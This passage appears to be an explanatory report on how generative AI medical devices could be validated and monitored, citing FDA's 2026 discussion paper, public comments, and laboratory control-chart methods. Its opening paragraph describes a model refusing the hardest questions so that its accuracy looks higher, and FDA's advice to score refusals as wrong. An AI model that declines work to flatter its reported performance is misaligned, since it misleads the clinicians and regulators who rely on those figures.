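The draft also warns about software that rejects poor-quality input, and the warning applies equally to models that refuse to answer. Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 720 right, while model B answers all 1,000 and gets 820 right. Model A appears more accurate, at 90 per cent against 82, but it may have refused the hardest questions. FDA recommends reporting how many cases the software dropped and recalculating the results as if it had got them all wrong, which would lower model A's accuracy to 72 per cent.

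#### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA says it does not set expectations for the evidence in future applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the main guidance documents took years to appear after a similar 2019 paper on AI.

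FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one partial exception, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed medical protocol.

FDA doubts that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative AI, because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample, Eglovitch reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The tests that FDA is considering still include several laboratory methods. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to FDA, lists ten groups of tests from FDA's paper. One group covers repeated runs, paraphrased requests,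 changes in the order of the input and long conversations. Repeated runs measure repeatability, and paraphrases and changes of order are suitable conditions for a reproducibility study. FDA's doubt therefore concerns how much of a model's possible use any test can cover, which precision studies don't address.

FDA also suggests testing the finished product in its real configuration, followed by some confirmation in clinical settings. One option is *shadow deployment*, in which the device processes real cases but doctors don't see its output. This would help with commutability because the test material would be real requests.

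For answers with no single reference, FDA suggests comparing the device with clinicians. The comparator could be the consensus of a qualified panel or the performance of a median clinician, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). This gives companies a practical standard where trueness is hard to define, but clinicians' judgements also vary, so their repeatability has to be measured too. Similar overall performance can also hide differences in the severity of errors. A model and a doctor may each handle 95 of 100 cases well, but the doctor's five mistakes could be minor omissions while the model's five are dangerous doses. The validation would therefore still need a separate limit on dangerous answers.

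Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that a company should derive its acceptance criteria from the requirements it sets when designing the device, but FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose output varies. Lenz thinks this question should come before the choice of assessment method. Starting with the error that patients can tolerate, as laboratories do, would answer part of it.

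The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) notes in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients and healthcare providers as well as companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rigorous evaluation but opposes judging a device's general "competency", a term FDA took from the assessment of doctors. The Chamber wants tests of defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and a record of where the device is and isn't reliable. This is closer to laboratory practice than FDA's approach, because laboratories validate an assay for a named substance.

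### Control after release

An assay can stop working properly after it passes a validation study, so laboratories regularly measure a control sample with a known value and plot the results on a *control chart*. The chart has lines two and three standard deviations above and below the average. Staff usually stop and investigate when a result falls outside the outer lines.

A hospital can do the same with a fixed set of check prompts. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch a supplier that changes its model without notice. Suppose a set of 500 prompts gives an average score of 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point from night to night. If the limits are set three points above and below the average and nothing changes, a score will fall outside them about once in 370 nights. Two-point limits would give a false alarm about every three weeks.

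Small changes take longer to detect with the wider limits. If the model's true score falls by two points, each night has only a 16 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, so the hospital would wait about six nights on average. The seven-night average has a standard deviation of only 0.38 points, so its three-standard-deviation limit is about 1.1 points. After a full week at the lower score, this average would exceed its limit about 99 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to plot both the nightly scores and the weekly average.

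The total score can stay the same even when individual answers change, so a short list of critical prompts, such as the one about ibuprofen and apixaban, needs its own rule. A single dangerous answer to any of these prompts leads to an investigation.

Check prompts reveal changes in the model but not in its use. FDA lists other causes of declining performance, including changes in the patient population, missing or duplicate records and changes in how people use the device. Clinicians have to review a sample of real answers to detect these. The check prompts can also end up in the training data if a supplier trains on its customers' requests, so the hospital should replace some of them regularly. Laboratories measure a new batch of control material alongside the old one before switching, and the hospital can do the same by running old and new prompts together for a few weeks to set new limits.

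#### When the supplier changes the model

Lenz notes that FDA's quality rules require further verification when a company changes a device's design, but that a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. FDA has asked how companies should detect and handle a supplier's changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do so. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate for notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version.

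If both versions are available, the hospital can compare them on the same items, but it needs to know how often the old version's answers change between runs. Suppose that on 500 items, the new version gets 30 right that the old one got wrong, and 20 wrong that the old one got right. The net gain of 10 items and the 20 new failures could both be run-to-run variation. If the old version gets 100 of the items right half the time, two runs of it would also differ on about 50 items. Running each version several times would show which items the update has really affected.

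After an update, the hospital should repeat the five-day check, the interference tests and the comparison between benchmark items and real requests. The acceptance limits stay the same because they are based on what patients need. Carey and colleagues also suggest running the five-day check after a laboratory corrects a fault found in an outside proficiency test. A hospital could do the same after a supplier repairs a model.

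FDA has not decided how much control it wants over such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options that range from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change. One option in between is a *predetermined change control plan*, in which FDA agrees in advance to certain kinds of change so that the company can make them without a new application.

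### How much validation a changing model needs

When models change quickly, a six-month validation study may end after the supplier has withdrawn the model, and in the meantime patients may miss the benefits of a better one. Innolitics argues that a study before release is only a snapshot of one version and one group of patients, and that it can bankrupt a company before the company has sold anything. Innolitics would move most of the effort to monitoring after release.

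Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that FDA is considering a similar trade, in which it would accept "greater premarket uncertainty" and rely more on monitoring. Some companies object to extra monitoring too. MedTech Dive reports that the industry group AdvaMed, in comments on AI devices, argued that existing quality rules already provide strong mechanisms and that duplicate or prescriptive requirements could harm safety and innovation.

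These arguments are persuasive against repeating a long clinical study after every update, but weaker against analytical validation, where most of the work is writing questions, agreeing reference answers and setting limits, all of which the hospital can reuse. Rerunning 200 questions 25 times takes five days and little staff time if the scoring is automatic. Monitoring also needs a baseline, which Innolitics itself says the assessment before release provides. Without that assessment, a control chart would show that the score is stable but not whether it was ever good enough.

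Monitoring is also slow to find rare dangers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests, and clinicians review 50 random answers a week. On average, they would take 20 weeks to find the first dangerous one. If patients send 10,000 requests a week, they would receive about 200 dangerous answers in that time. A test of 3,000 requests before release would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing the problem before any patient saw it.

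The amount of validation should therefore depend on the possible harm. A short check and good monitoring may be enough for a tool that drafts appointment letters for staff to read before sending. A tool that adjusts insulin doses needs full validation before release, and each new version needs to pass the same analytical tests before it replaces the old one. Studies of whether patients do better can't be rerun in five days, so a company that relies on one needs either a supplier that will keep the tested version available or evidence that the new version gives equivalent answers in the cases that matter most.
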